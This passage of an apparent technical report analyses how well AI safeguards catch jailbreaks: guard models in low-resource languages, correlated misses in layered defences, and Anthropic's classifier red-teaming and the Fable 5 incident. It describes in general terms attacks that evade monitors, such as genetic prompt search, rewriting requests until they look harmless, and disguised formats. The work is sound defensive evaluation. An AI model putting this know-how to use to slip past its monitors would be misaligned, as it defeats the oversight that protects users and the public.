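The same pull can hide a slice that really is weak. Suppose the guard caught only 10 of 20 attacks in a thirteenth slice. With k at 110, the model would estimate the guard's catch rate there at 83%. Refitting the model with the new slice included would lower k to about 19 and the estimate to 69%, still far above the observed 50%. This matters because attackers look for unusually weak slices, and the model treats an unusually low catch rate as probably due to chance. A tester can reduce the problem by pulling each language's estimate towards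 those of similar languages, such as others with little training data, and by publishing the raw counts beside the estimates.

### Bad translations and disputed labels

If a translation loses the harmful part of a request, a guard that correctly lets it through will appear to have missed an attack, and more data won't fix that error. Translation models also sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which translated the SalamahBench prompts into dialects, initially refused 157 times. After retries and the use of a second translation model, two refusals remained.

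Native speakers rated 120 of the Egyptian translations on a five-point scale. The average score was 4.98 for preserving the harmful intent and 4.59 for sounding like real Egyptian Arabic rather than the standard form with a few words changed. If the translations stay too close to the standard form, the benchmark will understate the effect of dialect. People haven't yet checked the translations into the other four dialects, so a difference in results between, say, Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic could come from the translations.

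The labels can be wrong too. The two experts who labelled the SalamahBench replies as safe or unsafe agreed on 85.8% of them, and a third person settled the rest. Qwen3Guard matched the final labels on 84.7% of replies, so some of its apparent errors are probably on replies that people also disagree about.

When a guard model supplies the labels, its weaknesses can change the result. Qwen 3.8 27B gave the highest number of harmful replies to Moroccan prompts when Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard 4 judged them, but the lowest number when PolyGuard did.

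If a guard flags a prompt in English but misses a translation that native speakers have approved, the language is the likely cause. Khan and colleagues can make that comparison for Igbo, but SalamahBench has no English version. PolyGuard's 6.7% on SalamahBench may have little to do with Arabic, because Abdelnasser and colleagues appear to have shown the guards only the replies, whereas PolyGuard's instructions are to judge a request and a reply together. In Alibaba's tests on replies in many languages, PolyGuard had an F1 of 76 to 77, close to Qwen3Guard's.

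## Seven safeguards in a stack: whether layers miss the same inputs

An operator whose guard model does badly in Igbo could add a second monitor and hope it catches what the first one misses. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are combining safeguards at several stages, from training to monitoring after release, so that the failure of any one does less damage, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

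How much stacking safeguards helps depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. Real layers fall between these extremes, but few developers measure where. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody states how much a layer helps.

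### The joint miss rate

Suppose a stack has two layers and either one can block an input. An attack gets through only if both miss it. Write p₁ and p₂ for their miss rates and ρ for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. The joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

This formula rearranges the definition of correlation. The first term is the rate at which both layers would miss the same input if they were independent, and the second is the amount correlation adds to that rate.

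Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks jointly miss 1% if their misses are independent and 5.5% if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5. The same correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when each layer misses fewer attacks. If ρ is 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% jointly miss 1.9%, about twice the rate for independent layers, while two layers that each miss 1% jointly miss 0.11%, eleven times the independent rate. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about physical barriers. When each barrier rarely fails by itself, even an unlikely shared cause can account for most of the joint failures.

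### How a shared weak slice creates correlation

Two layers can work in completely different ways and still have correlated misses, as long as they are weak on the same slice. Suppose each layer misses 1% of nine tenths of the attacks and 91% of the remaining tenth, and that their misses are independent within each part. Each layer misses 10% overall, but together they miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 8.3%

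rather than 1%. The correlation is 0.81, and nearly all of the joint misses are in the weak tenth.

If the second layer is instead weak on a different tenth of inputs, each layer still misses 10%, but the joint miss rate falls to about 0.2%. The difference is even larger for an attacker who knows the layers and picks the best slice. That attacker gets 83% of attempts through when the layers share a weakness and about 0.9% when they don't.

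The correlation also depends on the mix of attacks. If every attacker moved to the shared weak slice, the correlation would fall to zero because the layers' misses are independent there, but the joint miss rate would rise from 8.3% to 83%. A low correlation on one test set therefore doesn't guarantee that the layers will catch a different mix of attacks.

Language models do share weak slices. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled 1,000 items whose correct labels were known. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared errors consisted of wrongly answering "contradiction". The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

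9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine were voting on labels, not blocking attacks, but a stack of similar models could have the same problem.

### Rules and AI judges

Misses are highly correlated for some pairs of AI agent monitors and weakly correlated for others. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five layers that check an agent's proposed actions, such as shell commands, before they run. One layer is a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four are language models acting as judges. The table compares two pairs of layers on 560 actions that should have been blocked.

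| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' misses have a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies doesn't seem to reduce the correlation much. When Yang added a DeepSeek model, its misses correlated with those of the Anthropic and OpenAI judges about as strongly as the Anthropic judges' misses correlated with one another.

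The rules worked well alongside another layer because the two missed different actions. But a layer also has to catch a reasonable share of attacks. On one set of 87 actions, mostly involving cloud services and infrastructure, the rules missed 46, so they would let through about half of what another layer missed if the two layers' misses were independent.

Improving a layer's own catch rate doesn't necessarily improve the stack. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every group of three judges already caught the additional actions that the new rules caught.

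The results also depend on what counts as a catch. One judge often asked for human review instead of blocking an action. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a request for review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. Only the 9.8% figure applies to an operator with no human reviewers.

Yang found no evidence of correlation between the rules and the judges on these 560 actions, but the data were too limited to establish independence. On an outside set of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the rules' misses were clearly correlated with the judges', though less than the judges' misses were with one another. The tests also didn't include an adaptive attacker, who could read the rules and write an action that matches none of them.

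### Seven safeguards and three kinds of attack

In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) used attacks that adapt to each safeguard. They tried to obtain 100 harmful behaviours from each of two small open models, Vicuna and Llama-2.

Five of the seven safeguards can block a prompt: a filter for improbable text, a statistic for flagging unusual tokens, a guard model, and two probes, one on an early layer of the target model and one on a middle layer. The other two change how the target answers. One adds instructions that encourage refusal. The other has the target answer several altered copies of the prompt, then returns one of the refusals or one of the compliant answers, depending on which are more common.

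The main attack is a genetic search that combines sentences that reframe a request, keeps the combinations that work best, and repeats. The researchers compared its prompts with plain requests and with requests that all carry the same optimized suffix. These are the shares of prompts that each safeguard blocked on Vicuna.

| Safeguard | Genetic search | Suffix | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
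| Unusual-token statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | 0% | 22% | 89% |
| Guard model | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The filter blocked every input in one class and none in the other two, much like the perplexity detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested. The middle-layer probe catches mostly plain requests, so it complements the filter, but neither helps against the genetic search.

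### Behaviours, inputs and the assembled stack

Testers can check whether these layers fail together in three ways. They can attack each safeguard separately and compare which behaviours they obtain, send the same prompts to every safeguard and see which get past more than one, or attack the whole stack at once. The results can differ a lot, because an attacker may need a different prompt to obtain the same behaviour past each of two safeguards, and each prompt may be blocked by the other safeguard. A prompt that gets past both separately may still fail when they run together, since some layers change what the others read. An attacker who faces the whole stack will also search for new prompts.

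Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, the correlation across behaviours on Vicuna ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was distinguishable from an undefended model attacked twice, so these correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. When Alotaibi and colleagues repeated the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguards, the results of two runs had an average correlation of 0.62, based on estimates ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. The highest pair exceeded that average by only 0.026.

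Most of the correlation arises because some behaviours are easier to obtain than others, whatever the safeguard. Adjusting for this lowers the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17. An earlier version of the study had no comparison without safeguards and treated correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 as evidence that the layers don't fail independently. That conclusion still holds, but the newer results don't show that particular pairs of safeguards share a weakness of their own. A modest shared weakness could have gone undetected, since a typical 95% confidence interval for a pair is about 0.34 wide.

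The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.11, but this doesn't mean that the others catch the attacks it misses. Two layers with very different miss rates can't have a high correlation, because the joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two. The attack got past the guard on 3% of behaviours and past the filter on 72%. At those rates, the highest possible correlation is about 0.11, which matches the pair's actual correlation. The filter therefore missed essentially every behaviour that the guard missed.

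The formula for the joint miss rate uses the correlation between safeguards on the same inputs. To measure it, the researchers ran 800 prompts from their searches through every safeguard. The filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their results had a correlation of exactly 1. This is little evidence of how the two work, since each was equivalent to having no safeguard. The guard blocked 786 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the token statistic 7.

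A safeguard can block many prompts yet add little protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the outcomes were almost the same as without it because Llama-2 would have refused most of those prompts anyway. The token statistic blocked only 295 prompts but stopped more of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The last column below shows how often the genetic search succeeded against whole stacks on Vicuna. The second column shows the estimate a developer could make by testing each layer separately and counting the behaviours on which every layer failed.

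| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Best single layer | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |

Without the guard, the other six layers together let through 57% of attacks, somewhat fewer than the best single layer but ten percentage points more than the estimate. Neither pair in the table stopped more attacks than its stronger member did alone, and the same was true of two other pairs that the researchers attacked.

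Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the optimistic estimates to interactions between layers. For the pairs, however, randomness in the attack could explain nearly all of the error. One run against undefended Vicuna succeeds on about 74% of behaviours. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, the formula gives the share on which two runs both succeed:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

A developer who estimated a stack's strength this way would credit two nonexistent layers with stopping an extra 7% of attacks. The estimates for the four real pairs were 7 to 9 percentage points too low.

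On Llama-2, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours even without safeguards, too few to compare pairs usefully. The correlation between two undefended runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. But the estimate for the six layers without the guard was again too low (1.3%, compared with a measured 6.3%).

### A different attack on the guard model

The guard model provided nearly all of the seven-layer stack's protection, so the stack's 2.3% result depends on how well the guard handles the attack in use. A second attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the request, got past the guard on 19% of behaviours, compared with 3% for the genetic search.

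The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per behaviour, compared with only 24 for the rewriting model. This difference probably explains much of why the rewriting attack did worse against every safeguard except the guard. Against the filter, for example, its success rate was 24%, compared with 72% for the genetic search. The difference also makes the result for the guard more worrying, because the rewriting attack succeeded about six times as often there with a thirtieth of the budget.

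The likely reason is that the genetic search leaves the harmful request inside an elaborate frame, which the guard recognises as a jailbreak, while the language model rewrites the request itself until it looks harmless. A test with only the genetic search would have correctly identified the guard as the strongest layer but missed its main weakness.

Both targets are old and small, and each attack is a single message. Stacks around current models may behave differently, particularly if their developers have trained the guards on rewritten requests.

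### When another layer is worth adding

Adding a layer that can only block can't let through anything the stack already stops. It lowers the miss rate whenever it catches an attack that all the other layers miss, however correlated their misses are, but the gain may be small. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) measured how much guard models that check a model's answers reduce the success of five kinds of attack. On average, one guard reduced attack success by 70.8%, two by 83.7%, three by 86.7% and four by 87.6%.

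A stack of six components also cut attack success on newer models, by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These figures are probably optimistic, because Luo and Han chose attacks that work well on undefended models, not attacks designed to beat the stack.

Layers that change the model's answers, rather than just blocking, could help more attacks succeed. On one set of 100 prompts for Llama-2, attacks succeeded 53% of the time with the safeguard that uses altered copies and 42% without any safeguard, although chance could explain the difference.

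The main drawback of adding a layer is more false alarms, because a harmless prompt has to pass every layer. Two independent layers that each flag 5% of harmless prompts together flag 9.75%. Luo and Han's six-component stack rejected about 8% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, whereas a pair of small guards rejected 1.2% and cut attack success by 85% to 90%.

On 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, Vicuna refused 8 without safeguards and 83 with the full seven-layer stack. Separate tests of the layers would have predicted 60 refusals. With the full stack, Vicuna refused 23 prompts that it had not refused with any single layer. On Llama-2, the full stack blocked all 300 attacks, but it also blocked all 500 harmless prompts, most of which Llama-2 already refused without safeguards.

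A fair test of a new layer compares it with other changes that would add the same number of false alarms, such as lowering an existing monitor's threshold. For a ranking failure like HiddenDetect's on SAA, a different kind of layer is probably better than a lower threshold.

The arithmetic changes when a second monitor checks only what the first one flags, as in OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's recent jailbreak classifiers. Both monitors must then catch an attack to block it, so the miss rate is p₁ + p₂ minus the joint miss rate. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 19%, while the two with the shared weak slice would miss only 11.7%. As in Google's cascades, the second monitor can't recover attacks that the first one passes, so the first needs a high catch rate on every slice, even if it flags many harmless inputs for the second to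 clear.

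## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, 2025 to 2026

The two-stage classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude models developed from a simpler system the company introduced in February 2025. Anthropic paid people to try to break a prototype of that system, then measured what share of a large set of generated attacks an improved version stopped.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system, which has one classifier for what the user sends and another for what the model writes. To train them, Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about which kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. A language model then generated harmful and harmless examples for each kind, and the researchers translated or reworded many of these and turned some into known types of jailbreak. The output classifier updates its score as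 the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through.

### 10,000 synthetic attacks

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, gives the best-known result. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share that succeeded fell from 86%, when the model relied only on its own training to refuse, to 4.4% with the classifiers added. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

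All these attacks tried to get answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers built them by combining published jailbreak techniques, techniques Anthropic's own testers had found, and changes to the text such as translation. They discarded any prompt that failed even against a model with no safety training. The paper reports the result for 5,681 held-out attacks, which use techniques the researchers had kept out of the training data.

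The 4.4% is an average over techniques and questions. If the set contained fifty techniques in equal numbers, two that always worked would account for 4 of the 4.4 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues checked for one such weakness and found that no single way of transforming the text got answers to all ten questions, but this check would have missed a transformation that worked on nine.

The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms within set limits. If the test prompts were part of that dataset, the result overstates the classifiers' performance, but only slightly, because tuning two thresholds causes little overfitting.

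The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is small enough to be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so this average too includes a category where the classifiers did worse.

### The search for a universal jailbreak

Before the automated test, Anthropic paid people to attack an early prototype, and they could adapt their attacks to whatever it blocked. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

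None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so few people would have wanted to use it.

Anthropic looks for universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

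Requiring an answer to every question is a kind of breakdown, since it records a separate result for each question instead of an average. But the result depends on where the monitor is strongest, unlike a worst-slice catch rate, which depends on where it is weakest. A monitor that let through detailed answers to nine of the ten questions would still pass, because an attack must get all ten answered to count as a universal jailbreak.

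The results depend heavily on which questions are chosen. Only four reports contained an answer to the most resistant question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. Nine reports contained substantial answers to more than six questions, and an attacker with that many answers might find the rest in a textbook.

The number of successful attackers also depends on how success is defined. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demo with eight questions that participants had to pass in order. The 339 people who passed the first question together spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. Four passed all eight, but Anthropic judged that only one had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline and said the other two did not meet its criteria.

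Someone who only wants the eight answers may not care whether one technique or several produced them. A universal technique is more dangerous mainly because other people can reuse it on new questions.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities, then two

Later testers found two classes of input that disguise harmful content so that neither of the older system's classifiers recognises it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three replacements. The first is an exchange classifier, which reads the model's answer together with the user's prompt. The second puts a classifier that uses less compute in front of the exchange classifier. The third, which Anthropic calls production-grade, uses a probe to check all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. For that 5.5%, the system combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's, and these are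 less correlated than the scores of two ordinary classifiers.

Universal jailbreaks are too rare to be a good basis for comparing systems, so the researchers also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail. They divided this count by the number of queries that paid testers sent. The table adds a 95% confidence interval for each rate.

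| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 0.050% |

These are Poisson intervals, which suit counts of rare events. They assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate per query. The upper end is the rate at which testers would find so few only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which they would find so many only 2.5% of the time. For the single vulnerability in the production-grade system, the upper end of the expected count λ solves

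e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025

which gives λ = 5.57. Dividing by 0.198 million queries gives 28.1 per million.

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older system's, but its interval contains the older system's entire interval. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so comparing the counts directly is useful. The older system received about 75% of the queries sent to the two systems. If both were equally robust, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 75% chance of being in the older system, and the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

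The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older system, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 4% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably an improvement, but the counts can't show which of the three is best.

These intervals understate the uncertainty, because a tester who finds one jailbreak may soon find a related one. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed testers the old questions with their marking schemes. It made these changes to help testers find serious jailbreaks, so the later results are probably more impressive. The number of queries also depends partly on the classifier, because the researchers counted only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused.

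Cunningham and colleagues also recorded how long each discovery took. The only high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade system took 30 hours to find, longer than the first in any other system. But this comparison favours systems with few discoveries, because the fastest of 13 will usually be quicker than a single one, even if each takes equally long on average.

### No universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours

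Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system, and none got all eight questions answered in even half the detail. Four attacks reached that level against the older system, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. One attack reached it against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries is encouraging but could easily be luck. At the older system's rate of four in 695,000 queries, testers would expect to find about 1.1 in that many queries, and would find none about 32% of the time.

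Results for the two-stage system depended heavily on who tested it. In 569,000 queries, paid testers found no attack that made the system answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. An attacker with similar resources could presumably have done the same.

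Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the production-grade system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals measured in 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with the version of the older system that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their tests, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The exchange and two-stage classifiers refused even less than the production-grade system, though the researchers measured each system in a different period. The production-grade system's clearest advantage is that it needs only 3.5% of the computing power that the older system's classifiers used.

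### What disguise costs the attacker

A disguise that gets past a classifier can also make the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, in its normal format and in two disguised ones. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one disguised format and 49% in the other.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first format removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about 51%. If v_i, the value of a success, falls by the same proportions, it is 0.15 for the first format and 0.49 for the second. An attempt in the first format would then be worth no more to the attacker, even if a monitor never caught it, than a plain request that the monitor catches 85% of the time. For the second format, the equivalent catch rate is 51%.

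A good classifier probably catches a larger share of plain requests than that, so the disguised formats would still be the attacker's best choice, though much less useful than one would expect from their catch rates.

The loss is greater for work with many steps. Suppose a task requires ten correct answers in a row and the model's accuracy on each is the same as on the science test. Its chance of getting all ten right is about 5% normally, 0.08% in the disguised format where it is more accurate and 0.001% in the other. A real attacker could recover some of the loss by asking again and comparing answers.

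The difference between the two formats worries Cunningham and colleagues. If one disguise reduces the model's accuracy much less than another, attackers can probably find others that reduce it even less. A developer that discounts a low catch rate on one type of attack because the disguise makes the model less accurate would need to measure that loss again whenever a new disguise appears.

### A gap in Claude Fable 5

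In June 2026, a weakness in catching one type of attack led to the withdrawal of a major AI model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with classifiers for cybersecurity and other high-risk subjects. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

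The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Trade coverage such as Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) also included the 99% figure.

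The 99% figure covers a single technique, which Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to block. Sangfor's guard model also scored very well on threats it had just learned. Anthropic's announcement gives no catch rates for other techniques, no false alarm rate and no count of the tests behind the 99%. Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier blocks more than 99% of attacks using one technique takes at least 299 tests without a miss.

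The repair could have raised or lowered the classifier's catch rates for other types of attack. The extra false alarms suggest that it now flags a wider range of requests, which may include some related attacks. But when Tehabsim and colleagues repaired MTK's weakness to one attack family on Llama-3, MTK's average catch rate for the other families fell. Determining which happened to Fable 5 would require comparing the old and new classifiers on the other types of attack at matched false alarm rates.

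Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that the model performed about as well on cyber tests as Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, because the classifiers detected the cyber work and passed it to Opus 4.8. This suggests a high catch rate for undisguised cyber requests, but the rate for jailbreaks could be lower.

Testers inside and outside Anthropic spent thousands of hours on these safeguards before the launch, but the government knew about the Amazon technique within three days of release. Either the testers missed this gap, and perhaps others like it, or they saw such behaviour and did not consider it a gap.

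### The safety margin

Anthropic's explanation is closer to the second possibility. After restoring access, Anthropic published four categories of cyber request. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as writing exploits, should always trigger the classifiers, even though security professionals also write exploits. Low-risk uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, help defenders more than attackers. The fourth category is benign work, such as debugging.

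The classifiers deliberately block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls this the safety margin, and it leaves an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers still some distance from anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and says that the Amazon technique got only requests within the margin past the classifiers.

To support this, Anthropic gave other models the tasks in the Amazon report. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

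Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks over 99% of these requests, which it describes as routine defensive work. If that description is right, the requests were mostly harmless, and the figure is closer to a false alarm rate than a catch rate, which counts only harmful inputs. If the requests were dangerous, 99% is a catch rate, and the old classifier had a serious gap.

The repair may also have made little difference to the help an attacker can get, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. This depends on whether Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards that stop the technique.

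Anthropic was judging its own product. It decided where the margin lies and whether the technique went beyond it, at a time when two of its newest models were off the market. It published the detailed categories only after the dispute. One of Amazon's results, the exploit demonstration, also fits Anthropic's explanation badly. Writing exploits is on Anthropic's high-risk list, so judged by type of task, the demonstration went beyond the margin. Anthropic's defence in that case depends on other models being able to do the same.

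SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported another dispute, from just after the launch, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. When a developer can reject a finding this way, its count of known jailbreaks depends partly on how it defines a jailbreak.

Others had a chance to check Anthropic's claims about the Amazon report. Amazon and the government worked with the company on the evidence for two weeks, and anyone who has the report can repeat the comparison with other models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but this is a general judgment, reported by the company under review. The end of the export controls doesn't show whether the claims were right either,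 because the government may have decided that the gap was minor or may have been satisfied with the repair.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that if one were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. A rule that judged monitors only on the type of attack they catch least often would indeed fail all of them, so regulators need some way to tell which weaknesses matter.

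### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for scoring cyber jailbreaks on four criteria. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts' work |
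| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on only one vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

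The sum of the scores determines the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The Amazon technique, as Anthropic describes it, would probably be CJS-0.

A catch rate does not measure how many kinds of task a jailbreak works on. Suppose a monitor protects twenty kinds of task, and testers try two jailbreak techniques equally often on each. The first always works on one task and never on the others, while the second works 5% of the time on every task. The monitor catches 95% of attempts with either technique. But if attempts are independent, an attacker who uses the second technique twenty times on each task will succeed on about 64% of the tasks, while the first technique will still work on only one.

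Anthropic's paid testing programmes already measured breadth roughly by counting how many of the eight questions an attack got the model to answer. The new scale extends this to attacks on different targets, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

A narrow jailbreak can still do great damage if it reveals, for example, an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. Several narrow jailbreaks can also add up to a broad one. In the tests of the early prototype, no single report contained fully detailed answers to more than five of the ten questions, but one participant reached six by combining reports. Under the draft, the assessor can raise the level above the calculated one in both cases.

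The assessor can't lower it, which removes one way for a developer to play down a finding. But the four scores depend on judgement, and a developer might give its own model a low score for capability gain. Independent assessors would be a better safeguard, especially when the developer wants to resume selling a product.

A jailbreak's severity level can also change over time, even if the model does exactly the same thing. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before any other tool could would be severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak technique becomes more severe once somebody publishes it.

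### Fewer false alarms in biology

Fable 5's classifiers also interrupted a lot of harmless work. At launch, Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model because it feared that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, called the cyber and biology filters "quite sensitive". It also quoted Anthropic's early data, in which more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. The switch would have been far more common for biologists.

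In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. Ordinary questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now mostly get through. Professional questions in fields such as virology and toxicology still trigger a switch.

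The 85% reduction in flagged requests doesn't show how the catch rate changed. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, including five real attacks. The new one would flag about 150, which could include all five attacks or none of them. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no number. Catch rates before and after the change, for each kind of dangerous request, would show whether the classifier had become more accurate or merely more lenient.

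### Fable 5.1 and its safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. In the system card, Anthropic explains that it chose a wider safety margin because the model has greater cyber abilities. The classifiers cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but "critical" is the highest level on the draft scale, so someone may have found a less severe one.

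Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores shows how much the safeguards affect performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks had no cyber content. The classifiers probably interfered with more than 5.1% of the tasks, since the weaker model that took over would still have completed some of them.

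paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker model. In those cases, the classifiers had presumably flagged the request, so a catch rate would count the attack as caught even though the attacker still got help. How much that matters depends on what the weaker model can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for the November models, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos by application.

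## OpenAI's system cards: ordinary traffic and hard prompts

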